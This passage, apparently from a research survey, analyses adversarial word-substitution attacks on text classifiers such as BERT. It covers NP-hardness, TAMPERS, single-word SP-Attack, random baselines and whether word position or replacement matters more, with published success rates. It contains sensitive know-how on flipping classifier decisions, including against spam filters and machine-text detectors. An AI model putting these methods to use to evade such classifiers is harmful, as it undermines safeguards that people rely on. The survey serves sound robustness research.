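Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, consider an attacker who may replace at most m words and wants to raise the probability of a chosen wrong class as far as possible. They prove that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the text. Their proof shows that anyone who could solve this problem could also solve the subset sum problem, which is to decide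 whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target.

Greedy search comes provably close under one condition, known as submodularity, which means that changes have diminishing returns. If f(S) is the highest probability of the wrong class that the attacker can reach by changing the words in set S, then for any smaller set A inside a larger set B, and any further word w,

f(A ∪ {w}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {w}) − f(B)

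If changing w helps at least as much early in the attack as it does later, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest value of f possible with the same number of changes.

Without this condition, greedy search can replace more words than necessary, as a made-up case shows. Suppose an attacker must lower the score by 0.40. Replacing word A lowers it by 0.20, and replacing B or C alone lowers it by 0.15. B and C form a phrase, and replacing both lowers the score by 0.45, while replacing A and either one of them lowers it by only 0.35. Greedy search replaces A first, so it has to replace all three words. A beam search that also keeps the version with B replaced finds that B and C are enough.

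Lei and colleagues prove that the condition holds for a simplified convolutional network and for a recurrent network whose running summary is a single number. They don't prove it for BERT. Their guarantee also concerns the probability reached with a fixed number of changes, not the number needed for a flip. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the condition may hold approximately for models like BERT. The small gap between greedy and beam search in their results is consistent with this, but a beam of eight versions covers very little of the search space, so the true minimum could be lower than either search found.

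### Attacks that minimise the count

An attack can reduce the number of changes by undoing some of them after the flip. *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-stage attack called TAMPERS.

1. For each word, test up to 50 candidates from WordNet and HowNet and note the largest drop in the score. Starting with the word that has the largest drop, put in the best candidates one after another until the decision flips.
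2. Restore the least important of the changed words. Then use a genetic algorithm to look for new replacements at the remaining positions that still flip the decision. If it finds some, restore the next word and repeat. If it finds none, return the last version that worked.

If the first stage changes six words, the second looks for a flip with five, then four, and so on. It searches only the positions the first stage selected, so it can miss a smaller set of changes elsewhere in the text. The table shows the share of words that each attack on BERT changed. SST-2 is another set of short texts from film reviews, with two classes.

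| Test set | Average words | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TAMPERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 225 | 8.7% | 5.1% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Yelp | 129 | 10.6% | 7.5% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| MR | 19 | 18.7% | 14.5% | 14.8% | 9.6% |
| SST-2 | 17 | 17.2% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 10.1% |

On IMDB, TAMPERS changed about 5 words per review, while TextFooler changed about 20. On MR and SST-2, TAMPERS changed about 2. It still flipped the classifier's decision on 99.6% of the IMDB reviews, and it had the highest success rate on every test set except SST-2, where TextFooler was one percentage point ahead.

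It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from restoring words. TAMPERS chooses from different replacements than TextFooler and BERT-Attack do, and all three rival attacks rank the words only once. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare TAMPERS with a full greedy search, which also changes far fewer words than deletion ranking. TAMPERS took 98 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 1,495 for a particle swarm, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that restarting the genetic algorithm after each restored word takes many queries.

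Changing fewer words doesn't always preserve more of the meaning. One MR sentence praises a "good film" for the people on both sides of the camera. TextFooler replaced five words and turned "in front of" into "in newsweek of". TAMPERS needed to change only "good" to "harmless", which is much fainter praise.

*PivotAttack* also looks for a small set of words, but it chooses words that keep the prediction the same when the rest of the text changes. It holds a candidate set of words fixed, randomly changes the other words many times, and records how often the label stays the same. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the word that raises this share most, until the share is reliably above a threshold. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" alone was not enough, but keeping "great" and "character" was. The attack then tries synonyms for these two words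 first. The size of such a set is not the minimum number of changes needed to flip the decision, because replacing one of its words may be enough, or none of the permitted synonyms may work.

### When one word is enough

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) found in *Single Word Change is All You Need* that many successful attacks changed only one word. Against BERT, TextFooler changed a single word in 49.2% of its successful attacks on MR and 17.0% on AG News. For CLARE, an attack that can also insert and merge words, the shares were 66.2% and 38.6%. They then used two measures of how often a single replacement can flip a decision.

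The first, κ (kappa), describes a word. Take all the texts that the classifier gets right, and in each one put the word w in every position in turn. κ(w) is the share of texts in which at least one position produces a flip. The second, ρ (rho), describes the classifier. It is the share of all pairs of a text and a vocabulary word for which no position produces a flip. If V is the vocabulary and |V| its size, then

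ρ = 1 − (1/|V|) Σ κ(w)

where the sum runs over all words in V. With two texts and three words, for example, there are six pairs. If one word flips both texts, another flips one and the third flips neither, the κ values are 100%, 50% and 0%, and ρ is 50%.

Both quantities measure how sensitive a classifier is to single words. They include flips from substitutions that change the text's meaning or break its grammar, so only some of the flips would be valid attacks.

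Computing them exactly means trying every word at every position of every text. Xu and colleagues limited the vocabulary to about 20,000 words made up only of letters, which still gives 400,000 versions of a 20-word sentence. On one graphics processor, the calculation for BERT took 197 hours for AG News and 115 hours for MR. They also developed a faster estimate, which handles each text as follows.

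1. Mask each position in turn and compute the gradient of the correct class's log-probability with respect to the mask's vector.
2. Use the gradients to estimate the log-probability for every vocabulary word at every position.
3. Test the substitutions on the classifier, starting with the lowest estimate, and stop after m failures in a row.
4. Test the words that have flipped the most other texts of the same class, each at its most promising position, and again stop after m failures in a row.

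This method counts a flip only after confirming it on the classifier, so any error makes its estimate of κ too low and its estimate of ρ too high. With m = 512, it estimated BERT's ρ at 91.5% on AG News (exact value 90.9%) and 86.4% on MR (exact value 83.8%).

A ρ of 83.8% means that the average vocabulary word can flip 16.2% of the MR sentences when it is in the right place. On AG News the average is 9.1%. 95% of words can flip at least 12.4% of the MR texts and 6.5% of the AG News texts. For the top 0.1% of words, Xu and colleagues report 49.4% on MR and 38.7% on AG News.

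Chandler (2025), in the MIT news office article *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, writes that the top 0.1% of words account for almost half of all reversals in some applications. The exact figures for MR don't support this. A top word can flip about half of the sentences, roughly three times as many as the average word. But thousands of other words can flip sentences too, so the top 0.1% account for well under 1% of all word-text pairs that produce a flip.

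The words that flip the most texts vary by task. On AG News, seven of the top ten relate to technology, and "Linux" alone can flip 49% of the texts. On MR, most of the top ten are negatives such as "never". Some of those flips may be correct, since adding "never" to a favourable review can make it unfavourable.

Xu and colleagues built an attack, SP-Attack, from the 50 words with the highest κ. It tries each word at every position, collects up to 50 versions that flip the decision, and returns the one with the best combined score for similarity and fluency. By changing one word, it flipped 93.5% of the MR texts and 82.7% of the AG News texts that BERT had classified correctly. TextFooler flipped only 35.6% and 11.1% with a single change.

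Much of this gap comes from the rules. SP-Attack requires a sentence similarity above 0.8, but the new word doesn't have to be a synonym of the old one. The attacker also needs the classifier's gradients to estimate κ in advance, although an insider could pass on the finished list of words.

To make classifiers less sensitive to single words, Xu and colleagues trained them further on texts with one word changed. They chose some changes at random, some with gradients, and some from words that are much more common in other classes. SP-Attack's success rate against BERT then fell from 82.7% to 33.7% on AG News and from 93.5% to 61.8% on MR, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. Across four test sets, it fell by an average of 30.4 percentage points for BERT and 21.2 for DistilBERT. The journal version, *Single Word Change Is All You Need* (2025), reports the same averages.

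The improvement was uneven. For DistilBERT on MR, the success rate stayed at about 73%. BERT's ρ on MR rose from 86.4% to 99.8% for texts from the training set but only from 77.2% to 83.1% for test texts. Much of the gain therefore did not carry over to new sentences. Retraining also helped less against attacks that can change several words. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on AG News fell only from 65.2% to 60.9%.

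### What the number depends on

Longer texts usually need more words changed, but those words are a smaller share of the text. An average IMDB review is about 12 times as long as an MR sentence, but TAMPERS changed only about three times as many words in it. A long review has more positions where a word can be replaced, so a thorough search can pick a few with very effective replacements. Length matters more when the search is weaker. In the same experiments, TextFooler changed more than five times as many words on IMDB as on MR.

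The number of substitutions needed also depends on the task. TextFooler changed about 9 of 43 words in AG News items, a larger share than in film reviews half as long, and the average κ is also lower for news. This is probably because several names and technical terms indicate the topic of a news item, while the verdict in a one-sentence review may depend on a single adjective. In SNLI, one word can determine how two sentences relate. Replacing "uniforms" with "garment" in "The boys are in band uniforms" was enough to change BERT's prediction.

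Jin and colleagues also attacked a classifier that separates real from fake news, and found it easy to make real articles look fake but much harder to make fake ones look real. After the attack, BERT still classified 19.3% of the articles correctly, a higher share than on any of their other test sets, even though TextFooler changed about 100 words per article.

"Linux" shows a similar imbalance, since it presumably pushes predictions towards science and technology. If a quarter of the news items are already in that class and the word flips none of them, its κ of 49% means it can flip about two thirds of the rest.

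Finally, the combined effect of the replacements has to exceed the margin. In the invented review with the "truly wonderful ending", the margin was 0.38 and "wondrous" lowered the probability of a positive label by only 0.25, so the attack needed a second replacement. If the probability had started at 0.70, the same drop would have flipped the decision with "wondrous" alone.

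## How often do random substitutions flip the decision?

In the best-known comparison, from 2018, random edits to a tenth of the words in a text flipped 0.5% to 2.7% of decisions. Edits chosen with the help of the classifier flipped more than 80% while changing a similar or smaller share of the words. Random edits flip more decisions when they turn words into unfamiliar strings of letters, when the text is short, or when the classifier's margin was already small.

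An unguided random edit doesn't use the classifier's output. The experimenter fixes the number of substitutions in advance and picks both the positions and the new words at random. Some published "random" baselines aren't unguided, because they choose replacements by their effect on the classifier's score or keep substituting until the label flips.

### The TextBugger comparison

In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) attacked three sentiment classifiers: a logistic regression (a simple linear model), a convolutional network and an LSTM. Their attack ranks words by gradient and, starting with the highest-ranked word, tries five kinds of edit on each. For "foolish", the edits are "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly", so only the last is a word substitution. Like TextFooler, the attack keeps the most damaging edit to each word and stops when the decision flips.

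The random baseline edited 10% of the words in each text, at random positions.

| Classifier | Test set | Flipped by random edits to 10% of words | Flipped by guided edits | Words changed by guided edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MR | 2.1% | 92.7% | 6.1% |
| Logistic regression | IMDB | 2.7% | 95.2% | 4.9% |
| Convolutional network | MR | 1.5% | 85.1% | 9.8% |
| Convolutional network | IMDB | 1.3% | 90.5% | 4.2% |
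| LSTM | MR | 1.8% | 80.2% | 10.2% |
| LSTM | IMDB | 0.8% | 86.7% | 6.9% |

In an average IMDB review, the random baseline changed about 22 words and the guided attack changed between 9 and 15. The comparison is more even for the LSTM on MR, where both methods changed about a tenth of the words and the guided attack still flipped 45 times as many decisions. Li and colleagues found the same contrast in toxic-comment classifiers. Random edits to 10% of the words flipped 0.5% to 1.4% of decisions, while guided edits to between 9.5% and 10.8% of the words flipped 82.5% to 94.8%.

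The guided attack used gradients and could test many edits per text, while the random baseline produced one altered version of each. Gradients alone don't account for the gap, because two other attacks, adapted from image classification, also used them and flipped only 24% to 41% of the sentiment decisions.

Li and colleagues don't state how the random baseline chose among the five edits. If it picked the most damaging edit for each word, fully random edits would probably have flipped even fewer decisions. The figures also describe small edits in general more than synonym substitution, which was among the edits the attack used least against online services.

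Those tests covered ten commercial services and ready-made models from 2018. They flipped the decision on 66% to 100% of the IMDB reviews without using gradients, but they included no random baseline.

### Random baselines in other early attacks

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, compared their attack, DeepWordBug, with a fully unguided baseline. DeepWordBug misspells important words by changing a letter in each, and the baseline does the same to randomly chosen words. Both can make up to 30 edits per text. The table shows the results for an LSTM that reads whole words. The guided version in the table ranks words by how much the score changes when the text starts one word later.

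| Test set | Classes | Average words | Accuracy before | After random edits | After guided edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 41 | 90.5% | 89.3% | 21.3% |
| Amazon reviews, star rating | 5 | 83 | 62.0% | 61.1% | 17.0% |
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 83 | 95.5% | 93.9% | 42.6% |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 54 | 98.7% | 95.2% | 28.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers (question topics) | 10 | 85 | 73.4% | 65.7% | 26.5% |
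| Yelp, star rating | 5 | 131 | 64.7% | 60.9% | 20.8% |
| Yelp, positive or negative | 2 | 130 | 95.9% | 95.4% | 34.5% |
| Enron (spam email) | 2 | 190 | 96.4% | 67.8% | 25.8% |

On average, random edits reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 6.8% of its original value, and guided edits reduced it by 68%. The median reduction from random edits was only 2.6%, and the average was higher because of the spam filter. Random edits lowered the filter's accuracy by almost 29 percentage points, more than edits to words chosen by gradient, which left it at 76.7%. Spam often contains odd spellings, so the filter may have treated a run of unknown words as a sign of spam, but this is a guess.

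On AG News, by contrast, accuracy fell by a surprisingly small 1.2 points, even though thirty edits could misspell nearly three quarters of the words in an average news item. The random version may have altered fewer words than the limit allowed.

The "random" baseline in the PWWS paper uses feedback from the classifier. Ren and colleagues replaced words with random synonyms until the label changed, so each text had many chances to flip. Accuracy on IMDB fell from 86.6% to 45.4% for a convolutional network, with 22% of the words replaced, and from 84.9% to 37.8% for an LSTM, with 18% replaced. About half of the correct decisions flipped under these repeated attempts.

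Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, also report a baseline that picks the words to replace at random. It flipped the classifier's decision on 52% of IMDB reviews. This baseline is partly guided too, because it chooses each replacement by its effect on the classifier's score.

### Random edits as training data

Some researchers make random edits to help classifiers. Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, enlarged small training sets by adding altered copies of each text with the original label. They used four operations:

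- replacing random words, other than stop words, with random synonyms from WordNet
- inserting a synonym of a random word at a random position
- swapping two random words
- deleting each word with a fixed probability

The number of words changed is n = αl, where l is the sentence length and α is the share of words to change. With α = 0.1, a 20-word sentence gets two changes. The synonyms can be clumsy. In one example, "sad" becomes "lamentable" and "back roads" becomes "backward road".

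Across five tasks, training on the altered copies raised average accuracy by 3.0 percentage points with 500 original texts and by 0.8 points with the full training sets. The improvement suggests that random edits usually leave the correct label unchanged, because otherwise the classifiers would have learned errors from the copies.

But a text can keep its correct label while the classifier's prediction changes. Wei and Zou trained a recurrent network on unaltered texts only, then gave it nine altered versions of each test sentence. When they plotted the outputs of its last layer, the altered versions lay close to their originals. This suggests that the predictions are stable, but the plot doesn't give a flip rate.

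Changing about 10% of the words helped most overall. Synonym replacement hurt accuracy at high rates, probably because it changed what the sentence was about. Swapping words helped less once α reached 0.3, since that many swaps amount to shuffling the sentence. Deleting up to half the words hurt accuracy severely.

*Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) found a similar pattern in classifiers that sort medical papers by type and study design. Replacing words with synonyms had a limited effect at a rate of 30% but caused larger losses at 50% and 100%, especially in the model not trained for robustness. Replacing medical concepts did more damage than replacing words with synonyms.

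### Any word instead of a synonym

None of the early baselines tests replacing one word of a text that BERT classifies with a completely random word, but the rate of flips can be roughly estimated. Xu and colleagues measured an average κ of 16.2% on MR, which means that a word can flip 16.2% of sentences on average when it is put in the best position. If every position in those sentences worked, a random word at a random position would also flip 16.2%. If only one of the roughly 20 positions worked, it would flip 16.2% / 20, or 0.8%. The true rate should therefore be between about 1% and 16%.

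For AG News, with a κ of 9.1% and about 43 words per item, the same calculation gives 0.2% to 9.1%. These rates apply to a single change. Xu and colleagues note that chance alone can sometimes change a prediction.

### Random word noise on newer models

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The models sorted voice-assistant requests, averaging 6.8 words, into 60 classes by following a prompt, without training on the task. Among the 28 models that classified more than 30% of the unaltered requests correctly, randomly swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on average and by 6.4 at most. Converting the text to lower case did not change accuracy, and removing punctuation barely changed it.

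The test used 500 requests and one random version of each, so the figures for individual models are imprecise. It also changed only the word order, without replacing any words.

A small loss of accuracy can also hide a larger number of flips. If random edits to 100 questions turn four correct answers wrong and three wrong answers right, accuracy falls by only one point, although seven decisions have changed. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, reports that swapping commonly confused words in multiple-choice science questions left average accuracy almost unchanged on every model tested, yet changed about fifty answers on each. The accuracy losses that Ganesh and colleagues and Gao and colleagues report therefore understate how many decisions flipped. TextBugger's success rates don't have this problem, because they count flips directly.

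Random synonyms can do more damage when the task depends on exact wording. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a language model graded students' answers, and synonym replacement made its grades less reliable than typing or scanning errors did. The model may have been right to mark some of the altered answers as incorrect, because a synonym can break an answer's grammar or change its meaning, for example by replacing the correct technical term with a wrong one.

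### Why misspellings can do more damage

A random synonym is still a word the model has learned, and its vector is often close to that of the original, but a misspelling may have no vector of its own. Older classifiers look up each word in a fixed dictionary and use one shared vector for everything they don't find. When "Computer" becomes "Computnr", the model receives this shared vector, as if the word had been masked. Gao and colleagues point out that seven letters can form about 8 billion strings, while a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words, so a random misspelling seldom produces another known word.

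BERT and newer language models split unfamiliar words into fragments. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) gives the example of "apepl", a scrambled "apple", which a tokenizer may split into "ap", "e" and "pl". One familiar token becomes three that have little connection to the word's meaning. The model must then work out the original word from the fragments and their context. The large language models in that study could often do this when the experimenters split words at random points, but they did less well than with normal tokens.

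Random typing errors affected the models in the voice assistant test very differently, lowering accuracy by 1.3 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 11.7 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and 25.9 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Ganesh and colleagues found that accuracy on clean text was a poor guide to how well a model handled noise, since Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean-text accuracy. Swapping neighbouring words never lowered accuracy by more than 6.4 points, perhaps because it leaves each word intact, but the two kinds of noise also differ in how much of the text they change.

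Classification can tolerate a lot of this noise. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested models on XNLI, a multilingual task similar to SNLI. Qwen models performed almost as well with a typing error rate of 10% as on clean text, and OLMo models lost less than 10 points even at the highest error rate. Mathematical word problems were more sensitive to typing errors, and Qwen's accuracy on them fell from about 40% to 27% at an error rate of 70%. Training on misspelled text can reduce the damage, according to earlier work reviewed in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025).

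A small student project offers weak evidence of a stable classifier. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained DistilBERT to detect spam in text messages and reached 98.75% accuracy. They then altered a few spam messages in a fixed order, replacing letters with similar characters ("netw0rk"), adding spaces, and then appending a harmless phrase such as "Thanks for your time." None of the messages they display changed from spam to legitimate.

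The project included no word substitutions and reports no flip rate over a larger sample. Even if none of ten randomly chosen messages flipped, the true flip rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The altered letters did change one decision in the opposite direction. They raised the spam probability of a previously missed spam message from near 0 to near 1. Hummel and colleagues describe the test as a limited check of robustness and don't claim that the classifier is secure.

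### Short texts and small margins

One random replacement changes about 15% of an average voice command but only 0.5% of an IMDB review. Wei and Zou scaled their edits to sentence length because longer sentences can undergo more changes and keep their label. Length seems to matter less when the share of changed words is the same. In the TextBugger comparison, random edits to 10% of the words flipped more decisions on MR than on IMDB for the LSTM (1.8% against 0.8%), but fewer for the logistic regression (2.1% against 2.7%).

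The effect of the margin shows when classifiers judge similar texts with different sets of labels. Gao and colleagues also attacked a convolutional network that reads individual letters. Changing up to 30 random letters per Amazon review lowered its accuracy from 95.2% to 93.4% at classifying reviews as positive or negative, and from 61.1% to 51.0% at predicting the number of stars. On Yelp, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.2% and from 63.5% to 52.6%. On each site, the two tasks had reviews of about the same length and the same noise, but a model choosing between three and four stars will often have a small margin. The word-level LSTM showed the same difference on Yelp but not on Amazon reviews.

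In the invented review with the "truly wonderful ending", the classifier's margin was 0.38, and deleting "wonderful" was the only one of the eight possible deletions that lowered the score by more than that. A random deletion would therefore flip the decision one time in eight. If the margin had been 0.05 and each deletion had the same effect on the score, deleting "truly" or "but" would also have flipped the decision, and the chance of a flip would have been three in eight.

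## Which matters more, the position or the replacement?

Position matters more when an attack may change only a few words, and the replacement matters more when it may change as many as it needs. Against BERT, TextFooler flips 87% of the correct decisions on film reviews when it first ranks the words, but only 21% when it changes the same share of words at random positions. Without a limit on changes, choosing positions at random usually lowers an attack's success rate by less than five percentage points, while choosing replacements at random can lower it by more than 40.

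To separate the effects of position and replacement, an experimenter chooses one at random and keeps the original method for choosing the other. The result depends heavily on when the attack has to stop, so experiments with and without a word limit need to be considered separately.

### Random positions with the same number of changes

Jin and colleagues removed the ranking step from TextFooler and chose at random which words to replace. They kept the same share of changed words and the same method of choosing synonyms. The table shows the results for BERT. The last two columns give the share of originally correct decisions that flipped.

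| Test set | Words changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, ranked | Accuracy after, random | Flipped, ranked | Flipped, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 16.7% | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% | 87% | 21% |
| AG News | 22.0% | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% | 87% | 14% |
| SNLI | 18.5% | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% | 96% | 34% |

The ranking produced about three times as many flips on SNLI, four times as many on MR and six times as many on AG News. The larger effect on AG News fits the earlier observation that a news item contains several words that indicate its topic. A random choice of nine words out of 43 will probably miss some of them, and the remaining ones can keep the decision from changing.

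Putting chosen replacements at random positions still flipped far more decisions than the unguided edits in the TextBugger comparison, which flipped at most 2.7%. That comparison used older classifiers and changed only 10% of the words, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much a good choice of replacement adds.

The experiment may somewhat overstate the effect of position. The 16.7% for MR is an average, and the ranked attack could change a larger share of the words in a difficult sentence. Jin and colleagues don't explain how they held the share constant. If the random version had to stop at 16.7% in every sentence, it could change fewer words than the ranked attack in the sentences that needed more changes.

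BERT-Attack shows a smaller effect. Li and colleagues tested the attack on MNLI, which contains sentence pairs like SNLI's but from more varied sources. BERT's accuracy on MNLI was 85.1% before the attack. The researchers replaced words in three orders.

| Order of replacement | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Random | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| Least important first | 27.2% | 15.0% |

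Even the worst possible order flipped about two thirds of the correct decisions. But the random order changed about 40% more words than the ranked one, and the reversed order changed 70% more, so extra changes made up for some of the poor choices. The sentences are also short, and in a sentence of 11 words, an attack that starts with unimportant words soon reaches the important ones.

Ranking helps less when the attacker sees only labels. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) ranks words with a method designed to explain individual predictions. The attack makes as many copies of a text as it has words, masks random words in each copy and records the classifier's label for each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the label from the remaining words, and uses each word's coefficient as its importance.

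Zhu and colleagues counted an attack on BERT as successful only if it changed less than 10% of the words, which allows one replacement in an 18-word sentence. With up to 1,000 queries per text, the ranked attack flipped 39.3% of the MR sentences, and the version with random positions flipped 30.1%. On SST-2 the figures were 36.5% and 32.1%. A few labels probably give only a rough idea of which words matter, so the ranking has a smaller advantage over random positions than a ranking based on scores.

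Choosing positions also made little difference to the label-only attack in *PivotAttack*, which chooses them mainly by starting with a set of words that keep the prediction stable. With 100 queries per text against an LSTM, the attack flipped 16.8% of the Yelp reviews and 50.6% of the MR sentences. With a random starting set, it flipped 13.7% and 46%, while changing almost the same share of words.

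*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) reports a larger effect for classifiers that detect machine-written text. Picking tokens at random lowered the attack's success rate by 20.81 percentage points. The replacement mattered too, since the attack became weaker when it replaced the important words with WordNet synonyms.

### Random order without a word limit

Yoo and colleagues compared several search methods, including one that works like deletion ranking but goes through the words in random order. Like deletion ranking, it continues until the decision flips or no words are left. The table shows the results for BERT. The share of words changed is calculated only from texts that every search method flipped.

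| Test set | Source of replacements | Success, ranked | Success, random order | Words changed, ranked | Words changed, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | HowNet | 91.9% | 72.3% | 5.10% | 7.46% |
| Yelp | Counter-fitted vectors | 33.7% | 29.9% | 6.85% | 8.18% |
| Yelp | WordNet | 54.3% | 53.9% | 9.38% | 11.16% |
| MR | HowNet | 53.6% | 48.8% | 7.69% | 9.93% |
| MR | Counter-fitted vectors | 17.0% | 17.6% | 9.62% | 10.1% |
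| MR | WordNet | 54.0% | 53.4% | 14.60% | 17.28% |

With WordNet replacements on Yelp, the random order lost 0.4 points. Across all 15 combinations of model, test set and replacement source, the median loss was 1.7 points, and the loss exceeded five points in three of them. With BERT, the random order changed more words in every case. In a 152-word Yelp review with HowNet replacements, it changed about 11 words instead of 8.

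These results seem to contradict the TextFooler experiment, where choosing positions at random removed most of the attack's success. The word limit explains the difference. An attack that can go through the whole text will eventually reach the important words, so a bad order mainly adds unnecessary changes, whereas an attack that must stop after a few words may never reach them.

The invented review "A slow start but a truly wonderful ending" shows how large this difference can be. The attack had to replace "wonderful" and "truly", and the review contains five words that are not stop words. Suppose no other pair works. An attack that replaces two of the five words at random picks the right pair one time in ten. If it keeps replacing words at random until the decision flips, it always reaches both, after four replacements on average.

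More generally, suppose a flip depends on k particular words out of n. A random selection of k words includes all of them with probability 1/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k words from n. Replacing words one at a time in random order reaches the last of them after k(n + 1)/(k + 1) words on average. With three words out of 20, a random selection succeeds about once in 1,140 attempts, while replacement in random order takes about 16 words on average. Real texts usually offer several combinations that work, which improves the odds, but the two kinds of attack still differ in the same way.

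Among the replacement sources, only HowNet produces losses above five points: 19.6 for BERT on Yelp, 12.2 for the LSTM on MR and 6.9 for the LSTM on Yelp. This may be because the whole altered text must stay similar to the original. HowNet offers many replacements, so an attack that takes words in random order can make many nearly useless changes early on, each using up some of the permitted difference. The similarity rule may therefore limit how many words the attack can change, stopping it before it reaches the words that matter.

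That cannot be the full explanation, because a gap also appears without such a rule. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, attacked BERT with WordNet replacements and required only that the part of speech stay the same. Their ranked attack flipped 96.4% of the IMDB reviews by changing 7.5% of the words, or about 16 per review. With a random order, it flipped 90.5% and changed 13.3% of the words, or about 29 per review. On Yelp and MNLI, the random order also lowered the success rate by five to six percentage points. These attacks also cannot revise a poor early choice, which probably contributes to the gap.

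A result from named-entity recognition, which finds names in a text and labels them as people, places and so on, is harder to explain. In *Breaking BERT*, Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021) replaced words around a name with synonyms until BERT mislabelled the name or no words were left. The attack succeeded for 37.3% of the names with ranking and 9.5% without it, even though the procedure has no word limit.

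The attack without ranking also changed fewer words, 6.9% instead of 13.8%. Dirkson and colleagues write that it needed fewer changes to succeed. A simpler explanation is that it succeeded only on the easiest names, where one or two changes were enough. It is still unclear why it failed on the other names if it could try every word. The task also differs from text classification, because a name's label depends mostly on the words right next to it, so most positions in a long sentence are useless to the attack.

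### What a ranking costs, and what it should measure

Replacing words in a random order avoids the queries needed to rank them. On MR with counter-fitted replacements, Yoo and colleagues found that a random order averaged 12 queries per successful attack, while deletion ranking averaged 29 with about the same success rate. But they also found that ranking works better at all but the smallest query budgets.

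Like PWWS, the ranking by Maheshwary and colleagues takes the replacements into account and multiplies two measurements for each word. One is the weight that a separate model, trained on other data, gives the word when it classifies the text. The other is the largest drop in the target's score caused by any of a sample of the word's replacements. To save queries, the attack groups nearly identical versions of the text and tests only one from each group.

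Maheshwary and colleagues also tested each measurement alone.

| Ranking | Words changed, IMDB | Words changed, Yelp | Words changed, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 13.3% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Importance of the word only | 9.3% | 11.0% | 11.7% |
| Effect of its replacements only | 8.0% | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| Both | 7.5% | 9.8% | 9.6% |

On all three test sets, ranking words by the effect of their replacements required fewer substitutions than ranking them by the importance of the original word. Combining the two rankings required the fewest, but only by a small margin. An attacker who knows what each replacement can do therefore gains little from also knowing how much the classifier relies on the original word.

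### Random replacements

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, randomised both the position and the replacement within the same search spaces. Their random trial visits the positions in a shuffled order and draws one replacement for each from the word's 50 nearest neighbours, or from those that pass the constraints. It queries the classifier with each new text and keeps the replacement only if it helps. A second version, repeated sampling, keeps going through the text until the decision flips or it reaches a maximum number of draws.

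The experiments used three levels of constraint. Under the tight constraints, the new word must have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the old one and be the same part of speech. The altered text must also reach 0.9 on BERTScore, which compares two texts using BERT's vectors for their words. The relaxed constraints lower both thresholds to 0.7, and the third setting removes all constraints. The table shows the results for BERT on MR. Each cell gives the success rate, with the share of words changed in brackets.

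| Attack | Tight | Relaxed | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 20.6% (9.6%) | 84.6% (14.2%) | 100% (9.2%) |
| Ranked positions, best replacement | 17.0% (11.7%) | 78.8% (20.1%) | 99.8% (16.4%) |
| Random positions, best replacement | 16.8% (12.9%) | 76.7% (22.9%) | 99.6% (20.2%) |
| Random positions, one random draw each | 11.5% (11.9%) | 33.6% (20.4%) | 68.3% (50.6%) |
| Repeated sampling | 17.3% (13.9%) | 63.9% (27.9%) | 98.7% (37.5%) |

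The second, third and fourth rows separate the effect of position from the effect of replacement. Under the relaxed constraints, switching from ranked to random positions lowers the success rate by 2.1 points, and switching from the best replacement to a single random draw lowers it by another 43.1 points. On SNLI the corresponding losses are 1.1 and 40.0 points. None of these attacks has a word limit, so the table shows how much the replacement matters when the attack can visit every position.

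Part of this advantage comes from making more attempts. An attack that picks the best replacement may test dozens of candidates for a word, while the random trial tests one. Without constraints, the random trial used 12 queries per sentence, random positions with the best replacement used 173, and greedy search used 1,112.

DiscreteZOO, the method Berger and colleagues set out to test, falls between these extremes. It ranks the positions, then samples up to 10 neighbours of each word and uses their scores to estimate which change in the word's vector would most disrupt the classifier's prediction. Under the relaxed constraints, it flipped 60.5% of the MR sentences, while an attack that ranked the words the same way but tested every permitted candidate flipped 78.2%.

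An attacker can also choose replacements without testing several of them. Berger and colleagues repeated the random trial but always took either the permitted word furthest from the original or the closest one. Without constraints, the furthest words flipped the classifier's decision on 78.3% of the sentences and the closest on 55.5%, and random choices fell in between. Larger changes to the word vectors flip more decisions, but the furthest neighbours are also the least likely to be synonyms.

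### Random trial with feedback is a search

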